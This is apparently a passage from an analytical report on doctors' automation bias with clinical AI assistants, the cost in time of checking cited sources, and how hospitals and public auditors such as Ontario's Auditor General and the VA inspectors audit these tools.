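These methods catch different errors. Gut feeling works best on familiar subjects, but the doctors also used language models for rare and difficult cases, where they know least. Asking further questions can expose an inconsistent answer, but not an error that the model repeats every time. A website's reputation doesn't show whether the page supports the recommended dose. Looking up the answer in an independent guidebook is the strongest of these checks, but also the slowest.

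Nobody observed how often the doctors did any of this. Five of the 15 had a significant IT role or specialist IT knowledge, so they may have been more careful than most. Some valued the assistant because it saved them from searching for articles, so they would have little reason to repeat the search as a check. One US doctor worried that people would get into the habit of clicking through and miss bad recommendations.

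Doctors also say they want evidence. *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) found that their scepticism often came from not seeing how a model had obtained the evidence for its diagnosis. It judged that they are unlikely to adopt unexplained conclusions when the risk is high. In experiments, however, many doctors have accepted wrong advice.

### Experiments with wrong advice

Automation bias is older than language models. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers.

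*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial conducted in Pakistan in summer 2025. The 44 physicians had each completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

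| Measure | Unmodified advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages include the three cases with sound advice. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the reasoning score in those cases fell by about 28 points. Every participant had received the training, so it didn't prevent the drop, although it may have reduced it. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed AI advice is worse than no AI advice.

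Real assistants probably make errors in fewer than half of cases. This reduces overall harm but may make each error harder to catch, because a doctor who has seen 50 good answers in a row has little reason to check the next one closely.

Other studies found smaller effects or none. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested an image-analysis program, not a language model, that estimates the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue sample. In 67 of 560 assessments made with AI advice, experts moved their estimate across a 25% threshold to the program's side. The switch corrected an error in 29 cases and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one in 38 (7% of the 560). Time pressure didn't make these harmful switches more common, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

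*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial with real patients. A classifier could barely distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by doctors who didn't, which the researchers interpret as evidence that doctors weren't copying its assessments. This suggests that doctors weren't copying wholesale, but it doesn't show whether they would catch a wrong assessment. The notes could look alike overall even if a few repeated the chatbot's errors.

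### Whether explanations help doctors reject errors

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups. One group had no AI. The second got GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, the third got its diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, and the fourth got a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases, for 2,020 assessments in total.

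Radiologists shown GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were right more often than those without AI, by 12.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2), and more often than those given a diagnosis with little or no explanation, by 7.2 points (0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct GPT-4's errors.

The data on wrong diagnoses don't support that conclusion well. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time when it came with step-by-step reasoning, and 25.0% or 30.6% of the time when it didn't, depending on whether the brief accompanying text was correct. The list of five was clearly harmful here, since radiologists adopted its first suggestion in 63% to 80% of the cases where it was wrong.

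The advice was also slightly better in the step-by-step group, where GPT-4 got 80% of the cases right instead of 75%. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage in an analysis that adjusted for this difference. But when Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, they found no significant benefit. They point out that this restriction removes the cases where the format mattered most.

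*AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations didn't eliminate the harm.

### When doctors do read the evidence

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians working in dermatology each answer 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each one, the physicians saw an assistant's answer with the passages it cited. They had to rate whether each passage supported that answer before they could keep or change their own.

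The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. No comparison group reconsidered its answers without advice or saw the advice without citations, so the gain can't be attributed to the citations.

The ratings matter most where the physician and the assistant disagreed and one of them was right.

| Situation | Outcome | At least one passage rated as supporting | No passage rated as supporting |
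|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant right, physician wrong | Physician switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Assistant wrong, physician right | Physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

In 48 decisions, the physician had been right and the assistant was wrong. In 23 of these, the physician still judged that a passage supported the assistant's answer. Chanda and colleagues argue that no source could have supported a wrong answer, and that physicians had mistaken a passage on the right disease or drug for proof. If so, these physicians missed the mismatch between passage and answer about half the time, even though they had known the right answer and had just been asked to look for a mismatch.

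The numbers are small, so the 34.8% could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 53%. The direction of cause is also uncertain. The physicians rated the passages after seeing the assistant's answer, so some may have judged the passages generously because they already found the answer convincing.

In the published counts, the assistant's answer was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), so physicians who copied it every time would have done better than the 82.6% they achieved. But in 692 decisions (94.0%), at least one of them, the physician or the assistant, was right at the start, so a physician who could always tell which answer was right would have done better than the assistant. A doctor's check can therefore improve accuracy, but these doctors achieved little of that possible improvement.

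### How long a check takes

If checking a source takes one minute, an answer with seven claims and one source for each takes seven minutes to check. That is 70% of a ten-minute consultation and 47% of a 15-minute one, and the doctor also has to talk to and examine the patient. The table compares this with other ways of presenting the evidence. The times per item are assumed, not measured.

| What the doctor checks | Time for seven claims | Share of a 15-minute consultation |
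|---|---|---|
| Whole papers, at three minutes each to find and read the passage | 21 minutes | 140% |
| Links to the relevant page, at one minute each | 7 minutes | 47% |
| Quotations on screen, at ten seconds each | 1.2 minutes | 8% |
| Quotations, plus one minute for each claim that its quotation doesn't fully support (GPT-5.4) | 2.9 minutes | 19% |
| The same for Claude Opus 5 | 5.6 minutes | 37% |

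The last two rows use the support rates from the claim funnel (75.6% and 37.1%). A poorly chosen quotation saves much less time than intended, because the doctor still has to open the source.

Many products cite more than seven sources. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined 3,481 medical questions and found that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, averaged 8.5 sources when they cited any. *Sources of Truth* (2026) found a median of 10 to 12 citations in English answers to mental health questions from ChatGPT, Google and Perplexity. For questions about medication, the average was 44. A clinician is unlikely to open 44 sources during a consultation, and a list that long makes it hard to find the one that matters.

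Readers can quickly judge passages shown on screen. Chanda and colleagues estimated that their 16 questions would take 20 to 30 minutes, or about 75 to 113 seconds each, including the time to answer. They kept the reading short by excluding answers with more than five citations.

The time saved by using an AI assistant may be less than the time needed to check it. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared doctors who could use a language model with doctors who had only conventional resources. As *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* recounts, the 50 doctors took 519 seconds per case with the model and 565 without it, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Even if the difference were real, 46 seconds would not be enough to check one source at a minute each. In a later trial that *AI Consilium*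 summarises, doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, which is another argument for short quotations. But a quotation shows the reader only what the assistant selected. It may leave out that the trial excluded patients over 75, which a doctor could find in the whole paper. The experiments above didn't compare the two formats directly. If the quotation linked to its paragraph in the source, the doctor could at least read on when something seemed to be missing.

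### Remedies that researchers have tested

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and put deliberate errors in three of the recommendations. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a score and a traffic light based on how three models from different families rated the recommendation's accuracy. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher on reasoning than the other physicians (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

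This trial is the best evidence for any of the remedies, though the true benefit could be very small. It can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure. The warning also applied to the whole recommendation, so the trial didn't test flagging individual claims with weak citations.

Warnings would be less reliable in practice, where errors are rarer. A traffic light might, for example, turn red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 20% of right ones. If half of the recommendations are wrong, as in the trial, 80% of red lights are justified. If 5% are wrong, only 17% of red lights are justified, and doctors may learn to ignore them.

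Chanda and colleagues used a model to highlight the sentences relevant to the question. The model was not given the assistant's answer, so the highlighting couldn't favour it. Since every physician saw the highlights, the study can't show whether they helped. They weren't enough to prevent errors, because physicians still gave up a correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought a passage supported a wrong one.

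*Committing to a judgement first.* The same 15 cases show the limits of this remedy, because all the physicians had recorded their own answer before seeing the assistant's. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved diagnoses compared with conventional resources, both as a first opinion and as a second opinion. Committing first may also make the assistant less useful. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on older diagnostic software in which suggestions improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but had little benefit afterwards. The doctor's initial answer is still worth recording for an audit, since it shows whether the assistant changed the decision.

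Chanda and colleagues suggest other designs that have not yet been tested, such as flagging answers for which the search found little, or showing whether a passage proves the answer or is only about the same subject.

### Who should do the checking

One view is that showing doctors the evidence when they use an assistant protects patients, because the doctor is the last person who can stop an error and often the only one who knows the patient. For example, a hospital can verify that a guideline recommends 5 mg, but the doctor knows that the patient has stopped eating. Chanda and colleagues' results give this view some support. When physicians judged that no passage supported a wrong answer, they almost always kept their own. They could not have made that judgment without seeing the assistant's sources.

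The opposing view is that visible evidence shifts work and blame to the doctor, while the developer and the hospital can claim to have provided everything needed. One US doctor whom Super and colleagues interviewed expected that, if he had to defend himself in court, he would get more sympathy for following a standard textbook than for following ChatGPT's advice. He also said he wouldn't keep the assistant's references but could always go back to a textbook. A link beside each claim could make his position worse, because a lawyer could ask why he hadn't clicked on it.

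Doctors also differ in how well they can check AI advice. In interviews that predate current assistants, Health Education England heard that junior staff may accept AI advice too readily on conditions they have seldom treated. Interviewees also thought most healthcare workers didn't know enough to ask meaningful questions about how an AI model was designed. In a small simulation, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* likewise found much less automation bias among radiology residents with more training. If safety depends on the doctor's skill at checking, patients who see a junior doctor are less protected.

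If 500 doctors each received four answers a day, with seven claims per answer, checking every source at a minute per claim would take them a total of 233 hours a day. They would repeat much of each other's work, because many doctors ask about the same drugs and guidelines. A hospital team could instead check a sample of 200 answers in about 23 hours and have the vendor fix any recurring fault for everyone. Super and colleagues also want developers to build safeguards into their tools so that safety depends less on each doctor's own methods.

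Checking a sample can't catch the one wrong answer that a particular doctor is about to follow, so the doctor still needs to check, but doesn't need to read all seven sources. The developer can test whether each quotation supports its claim before displaying it, and the hospital can test whether the library is current. The doctor then only has to confirm the assumptions about the patient and read the passage behind the claim that determines the treatment, which might take a minute or two.

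This division is fair only if the doctor has that minute. The FDA's guidance accounts for the lack of time in urgent decisions, but a routine clinic with a patient every ten minutes can also leave too little time. A hospital that sets such a schedule shares responsibility for the checks its doctors skip.

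## How hospitals, laboratories and outside bodies audit an assistant

If a hospital audits a sample of an assistant's answers, its doctors don't each have to check every answer. The auditor sets the criteria, obtains access, draws a sample, grades the answers, traces the failures, orders corrections and checks again. Suppose a hospital's assistant answers 50,000 drug questions a year, and the hospital wants to know how often the advice is dangerous.

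### Criteria and access

The auditor should write down what counts as a failure before reading any answers, because awkward cases are easy to excuse afterwards. An answer might fail if its dose differs from the one in the guideline in force when the answer was given, if the cited passage doesn't support the dose, or if the dose depends on an unstated assumption of normal kidney function. In a laboratory, an AI-run analysis might fail if the saved code doesn't reproduce a reported number, or if the paper omits some of the runs.

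The criteria also need to separate serious failures from minor ones. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) cites a study of AI-written clinical notes with a hallucination rate of 1.5% and an omission rate of 3.5%. Major errors, meaning those that could have affected diagnosis or treatment, made up 44% of the hallucinations but only 17% of the omissions. The rates of major hallucinations and major omissions are therefore about the same, at 0.7% and 0.6%.

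How much an auditor can find out depends on their level of access. At the lowest level, they see only outputs, so they can ask questions and read the answers, as any user can. The next level adds logs and documentation, and the highest adds the model and its training data.

| Audit question | Outputs only | With logs and documentation | With model and data as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the user ask, and what did the assistant receive? | Known only for the auditor's own test questions | Known for every logged answer | Nothing more |
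| Which sources did it use? | The ones it cites | The passages its search returned | Whether a passage changed the answer, and perhaps which training documents contributed |
| Do they support the claims? | Yes or no, if the auditor can open them | Yes or no, for the edition it retrieved | Nothing more |
| What does the answer assume? | Assumptions it states | Unstated ones that conflict with the patient's data | Whether another value would have changed the answer on the same model version |
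| What remains unknown? | Limits it states | Failed searches and missing test results | Subjects that the training data barely cover |
| Who checked or changed it? | Unknown | Who edited and signed, and when | Nothing more |

For most hospital audits, the logs are more useful than access to the model, because an auditor can't learn from the model what a doctor typed on a given day or who signed the note. Hospitals have to negotiate for access to the logs. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, 2025 guidance from the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI, advises hospitals to reserve a right to audit vendors, but only to check that they follow the data use agreement. A hospital that also wants to see the passages an assistant retrieved needs a separate clause in its contract.

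### How many answers to check

Suppose the auditor draws 300 answers at random and finds no serious errors. The true rate could still be above zero. The usual upper bound is the rate p at which a clean sample would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099, or about 1%.

If graders find no serious errors in a random sample of n answers, the 95% upper bound on the serious error rate is approximately 3/n. A clean sample of 300 is therefore compatible with a rate of 1%, which would mean 500 serious errors a year in a system that gives 50,000 answers. The bound assumes that the graders catch every error. If they miss half, it doubles to about 2%.

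Now suppose the auditor finds six serious errors in 200 answers, a rate of 3%. The Wilson interval, which suits small counts, gives the range of plausible true rates:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p̂ = 0.03, n = 200 and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, this is

(0.0396 ± 0.0255) / 1.0192 = 1.4% to 6.4%,

or between about 700 and 3,200 serious errors a year. If the hospital had set a limit of 2%, this sample couldn't show whether the assistant meets it. With 24 errors in 800 answers, the rate would still be 3%, but the interval would shrink to between 2.0% and 4.4%.

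A random sample of all answers is likely to miss rare harms. Suppose five of an assistant's 50,000 answers could kill a patient. A random sample of 300 would have only a 3% chance of including at least one of them. But if four of the five are among 1,000 answers about children's doses, blood thinners or kidney failure, a random sample of 300 from that group would have a 76% chance.

The auditor must then weight the results by each group's share of all answers. If 15 of 300 high-risk answers and 3 of 300 others contain serious errors, the raw rate is 18/600 = 3%. But high-risk answers make up only 2% of the total, so the estimated overall rate is 0.02 × 5% + 0.98 × 1% ≈ 1.1%.

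Laboratories have fewer items to sample. If a research group ran 40 AI-assisted analyses and four were faulty, a random check of 20 would miss all four about 5% of the time, so it may be simpler to check all 40.

### When an update voids the result

A sample describes only the version of the assistant that produced it. Suppose an update corrects five of the six errors in the hospital's sample but introduces five new ones. The error rate is still 3%, but different patients are at risk, and the hospital's warnings to its doctors now concern the wrong drugs.

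The VA Office of Inspector General, which oversees the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), reviewed two chat tools. Neither could search the web then, so the auditors noted that the tools' knowledge was out of date. By the time they published the review, VA had reported that one of the tools, Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, could search the web.

The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI advise hospitals to have vendors tell them about updates that might require an unplanned check. A fixed set of test questions makes that check quick, but the auditor should keep some questions secret and draw some new ones, or the vendor could tune the assistant to the test.

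### Grading, tracing and checking again

Two clinicians should grade each answer separately, and a third can settle disagreements. A model judge can sort the answers first, as long as people check a sample of those it passed. Auditors have started using AI themselves. The VA inspectors used Copilot Chat, one of the tools they were reviewing, to go through interview transcripts and documents. They disclosed this and said they had checked its output against the originals.

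The auditor then uses the logs to trace each failure. Of the six errors in 200 answers, three might come from an old guideline in the library, two from details that the model added, and one from a doctor who changed a correct draft. A better model would prevent only the two errors from added details. Ojewale and colleagues also want investigators to measure how often clinicians accepted suggestions with minimal edits, since a fault is more urgent when doctors usually sign the draft without correcting it.

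Each correction needs a responsible person, a deadline and a test large enough to show whether it worked. If the error rate was 3% and the correction did nothing, a new sample of 50 answers would still contain no errors 22% of the time (0.97⁵⁰). With 200 answers, that would happen only 0.2% of the time.

### Who carries out audits

*Hospital committees* are closest to the patients. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI recommend that a new or existing committee oversee a hospital's AI tools. Its members may include executives, clinicians, and specialists in IT, privacy and patient safety. The committee should check tools that inform clinical decisions more often than those that help with paperwork, and keep the hospital's board informed.

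University research integrity offices do similar work, but they usually start with an allegation about a particular paper. They can demand the prompts, logs and code behind it. They rarely draw a random sample, so they can't estimate how common a fault is.

Hospitals and laboratories that audit the assistants they use are internal auditors. Verma and colleagues report that outsiders often don't regard internal audits as credible or independent, partly because organisations use different methods and rarely share the results. External audits address this, but if they come after an assistant is in use, harm can spread before anyone acts on the findings.

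Accreditors assess the organisation that uses an assistant. In June 2026 the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification based on the 2025 guidance, according to Digital Health Insights' *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification* (2026). Two Joint Commission executives told Healthcare Dive they expect hospitals to keep a register of their AI products and track changes to them. But the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026) notes that the programme doesn't evaluate or certify individual products, so a certified hospital could use an assistant with a 6% error rate, though it should have a process for detecting the problem.

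Regulators can compel a company to act, but many clinical assistants are not regulated as medical devices in the United States. Public auditors partly fill this gap by examining how governments buy and use AI, and two have published audits that cover clinical assistants.

### Ontario's approved scribes

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the province had approved 20 AI scribes for doctors to buy. The auditors worked from January to November 2025, using interviews and procurement records. They reviewed tests run by Supply Ontario, the purchasing agency, but did not test the scribes themselves. Supply Ontario had given every vendor the same two recordings of simulated consultations, and medical professionals had compared the resulting notes with the conversations.

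| Problem in the notes | Approved scribes affected |
|---|---|
| Recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed | 12 of 20 |
| Invented findings or treatment suggestions, such as "no masses found" | 9 of 20 |
| Missed key details about mental health in at least one recording | 17 of 20 |
| Missed such details in both recordings | 6 of 20 |

Every scribe in the table processed the same two recordings, so one difficult drug name could have caused most of the errors. The table therefore doesn't show that 60% of notes name the wrong drug. Two notes are also too few to judge a product, because a scribe that names the wrong drug in 10% of its notes would name the right drug in both 81% of the time.

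The audit has stronger evidence about the approval process. Accuracy counted for 20 of 530 points, and a business presence in Ontario for 159. Vendors needed 371 points in total, with no minimum for any one criterion, so a vendor could score zero for accuracy, security and bias controls and still reach 437. Vendors also produced their notes offline and signed a statement that they hadn't edited them. They could have processed each recording several times and submitted the best result. If they did, their scribes are worse than the table suggests.

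*If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons*, written for Healthy Debate by doctors who use scribes, describes this reliance on vendors' unverified claims as more important than the hallucinations. Will Falk, a consultant quoted by Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026), objected that the tests were several years old and that newer systems are better. The tests seem more recent than that, since the purchasing arrangement began in April 2025, but the results may well not describe the versions that doctors use now. That is a reason to test again, but the auditor did not explicitly recommend retesting the 20 scribes or checking notes already in patients' charts.

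Supply Ontario agreed to set minimum scores in future but refused to give accuracy, security and bias more weight. According to CP24 (2026), the minister responsible replied that doctors make the final decisions. But the auditor had found that the scribes didn't require doctors to confirm that they had checked a note.

### Chat tools at the US Department of Veterans Affairs

The VA inspectors examined VA GPT and Copilot Chat, two general chat tools that staff may use with patient information. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they interviewed leaders and reviewed policies, messages and meeting minutes. They also classified 135 prompts that staff had shared with each other. Of these, 79 were clinical, including 56 for writing notes and 17 for summaries.

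VA was already trialing an AI scribe that did similar work, and it required testing before use, monitoring and human oversight for the scribe. It didn't apply these safeguards to the chat tools, which its AI leaders compared to search engines. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a chat tool, unlike a search engine, writes new text that can go into a patient's record.

They also searched VA's incident system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found no mention of AI. This is weak evidence that the rate of harm was extremely low, because the system had no category for AI and VA had no way to identify which notes a chat tool had written. Staff could have reported harm from an AI-written note without knowing that AI was involved.

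The audit shows that VA had no way to find out how often the tools were wrong. The inspectors didn't measure this either, because they didn't grade any of the tools' answers. VA agreed with two of the three recommendations and accepted the other in principle, with April 2027 as the target date for all three. Some changes came sooner because the inspectors had published a warning in January 2026, five months before the full report. After the warning, VA gave its patient safety centre a seat on an AI committee and planned an AI category for the incident system.

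### How a correction reaches the people affected

After an audit finds an error, several organisations have to act, and if any one of them fails to, patients or readers may not learn about it.

| From | To | What has to happen | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Hospital | The doctor reports the error and mentions the assistant | The form has no category for AI, or nobody knows that AI wrote the note |
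| Hospital | Vendor | The hospital sends the answer, version and inputs | Nobody kept them |
| Vendor | Other hospitals | The vendor warns every customer with that version | It corrects the product without telling them |
| Hospital | Patients | Staff find the affected notes, review the charts and contact patients | The notes don't show which version drafted them |
| Reader or integrity office | Journal | An editor investigates and issues a correction or retraction | The editor takes no action |
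| Journal | Later readers | Databases mark the paper, and authors who relied on it recheck their work | A review has already used the false result |

Suppose a faulty template omitted a repeat blood test from 3% of the 4,000 notes drafted with it. The vendor can correct the template in a day, but about 120 patients may still be waiting for a test that nobody ordered. To find them, the hospital has to list every note drafted with that template, identify the patients with abnormal results and check which of them haven't been tested since. VA couldn't produce such a list of notes for its chat tools.

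The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI recommend that hospitals record AI-related harm and near misses in their existing incident systems and tell the vendor. They also recommend sending confidential reports that omit patient and hospital names to an independent body, such as a Patient Safety Organization, which can look for patterns across hospitals. Confidentiality encourages reporting because a hospital can admit an error without publicity. But because the reports are voluntary, they can't be used to measure how common a fault is. Other hospitals can also act on a warning only if it names the product and version. If an assistant is a regulated device, hospitals can also report incidents to the FDA.

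In research, the correction process often stops at the journal, as it did for nearly all the papers in which Maxim Topaz's team found fabricated references. Even after a paper is corrected, its errors can remain in later reviews, because the researchers who write them don't automatically learn about the correction. Databases already record which papers cite which, so they could notify these researchers.

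### Whether audits reward paperwork

Michael Power objects that organisations facing an audit produce whatever is easy to document, and that the documents then substitute for the work. Ontario's approval process fits this description well. The evaluators checked whether vendors' security reports arrived on time and noted any exceptions, but not whether the reports covered the risks of AI. Even then, 11 of the 20 approved vendors hadn't submitted an outside security report or certificate.

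The Auditor General recommended that AI scribes require doctors to confirm that they have reviewed each note. A click doesn't prove that anyone read the note, so the hospital should compare it with other records, such as the times of the doctor's other confirmations. A doctor who confirms 20 long notes in two minutes can't have read them.

Certification has a similar weakness, since a hospital can have a committee, a register and a training course without knowing how often its assistant is wrong. The Joint Commission's executives told Healthcare Dive that they had avoided being too prescriptive. One of them said that a small hospital's chief operating officer may also be the person who fixes the boiler, so a rule requiring seven specialists would exclude that hospital. This is a fair reason not to dictate who sits on a committee, but hospitals could still be required to grade a sample of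 their assistant's answers, since even a small clinic could grade 50 in an afternoon.

The two public audits are also evidence against the strongest version of Power's objection, because both examined what the paperwork failed to measure. Ontario's auditors used the procurement records to show that the scoring neglected accuracy, and the VA inspectors treated an absence of AI reports as a fault in the reporting system. Neither audit measured whether patients received better care afterwards, so they can't show that auditing is worth its cost. But it is much harder to satisfy an auditor with documents alone when the auditor chooses the sample, opens the sources and grades the answers.

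### Auditors paid by the audited

An auditor hired by the vendor has a reason to be lenient, because a harsh report may lose them the next contract. A hospital committee also has a conflict of interest if the hospital has spent millions on the assistant. A university's integrity office may hesitate to expose a prominent researcher.

Public funding is one way to keep auditors independent of vendors. Ontario's Auditor General reports to the legislature, and the VA inspectors have their own statutory authority, so neither depends on a vendor for work. But they can examine only a few products. For the rest, hospitals could pay into a common fund that assigns auditors, so that no vendor chooses its own, and could publish the methods and results. Small hospitals could then share an audit instead of each paying for one, though each would still need to test the assistant with its own patients and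 document library.

California's registry of AI auditors and Illinois' audit duty concern AI developers generally, not clinical assistants specifically. A registry can help a hospital find out who an auditor is, and a legal duty means an audit doesn't depend on the developer's goodwill. But if the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, neither removes the conflict of interest by itself.

Independent funding isn't enough if the vendor supplies the evidence. Supply Ontario didn't work for the vendors, but it let them generate their own test notes and accepted their word that the notes were unedited. The Auditor General recommended live demonstrations for future purchases, and Supply Ontario agreed to consider them. A vendor can still prepare for a demonstration, so the auditor should bring recordings the vendor hasn't heard. After the purchase, the auditor should draw the sample directly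 from the hospital's logs.
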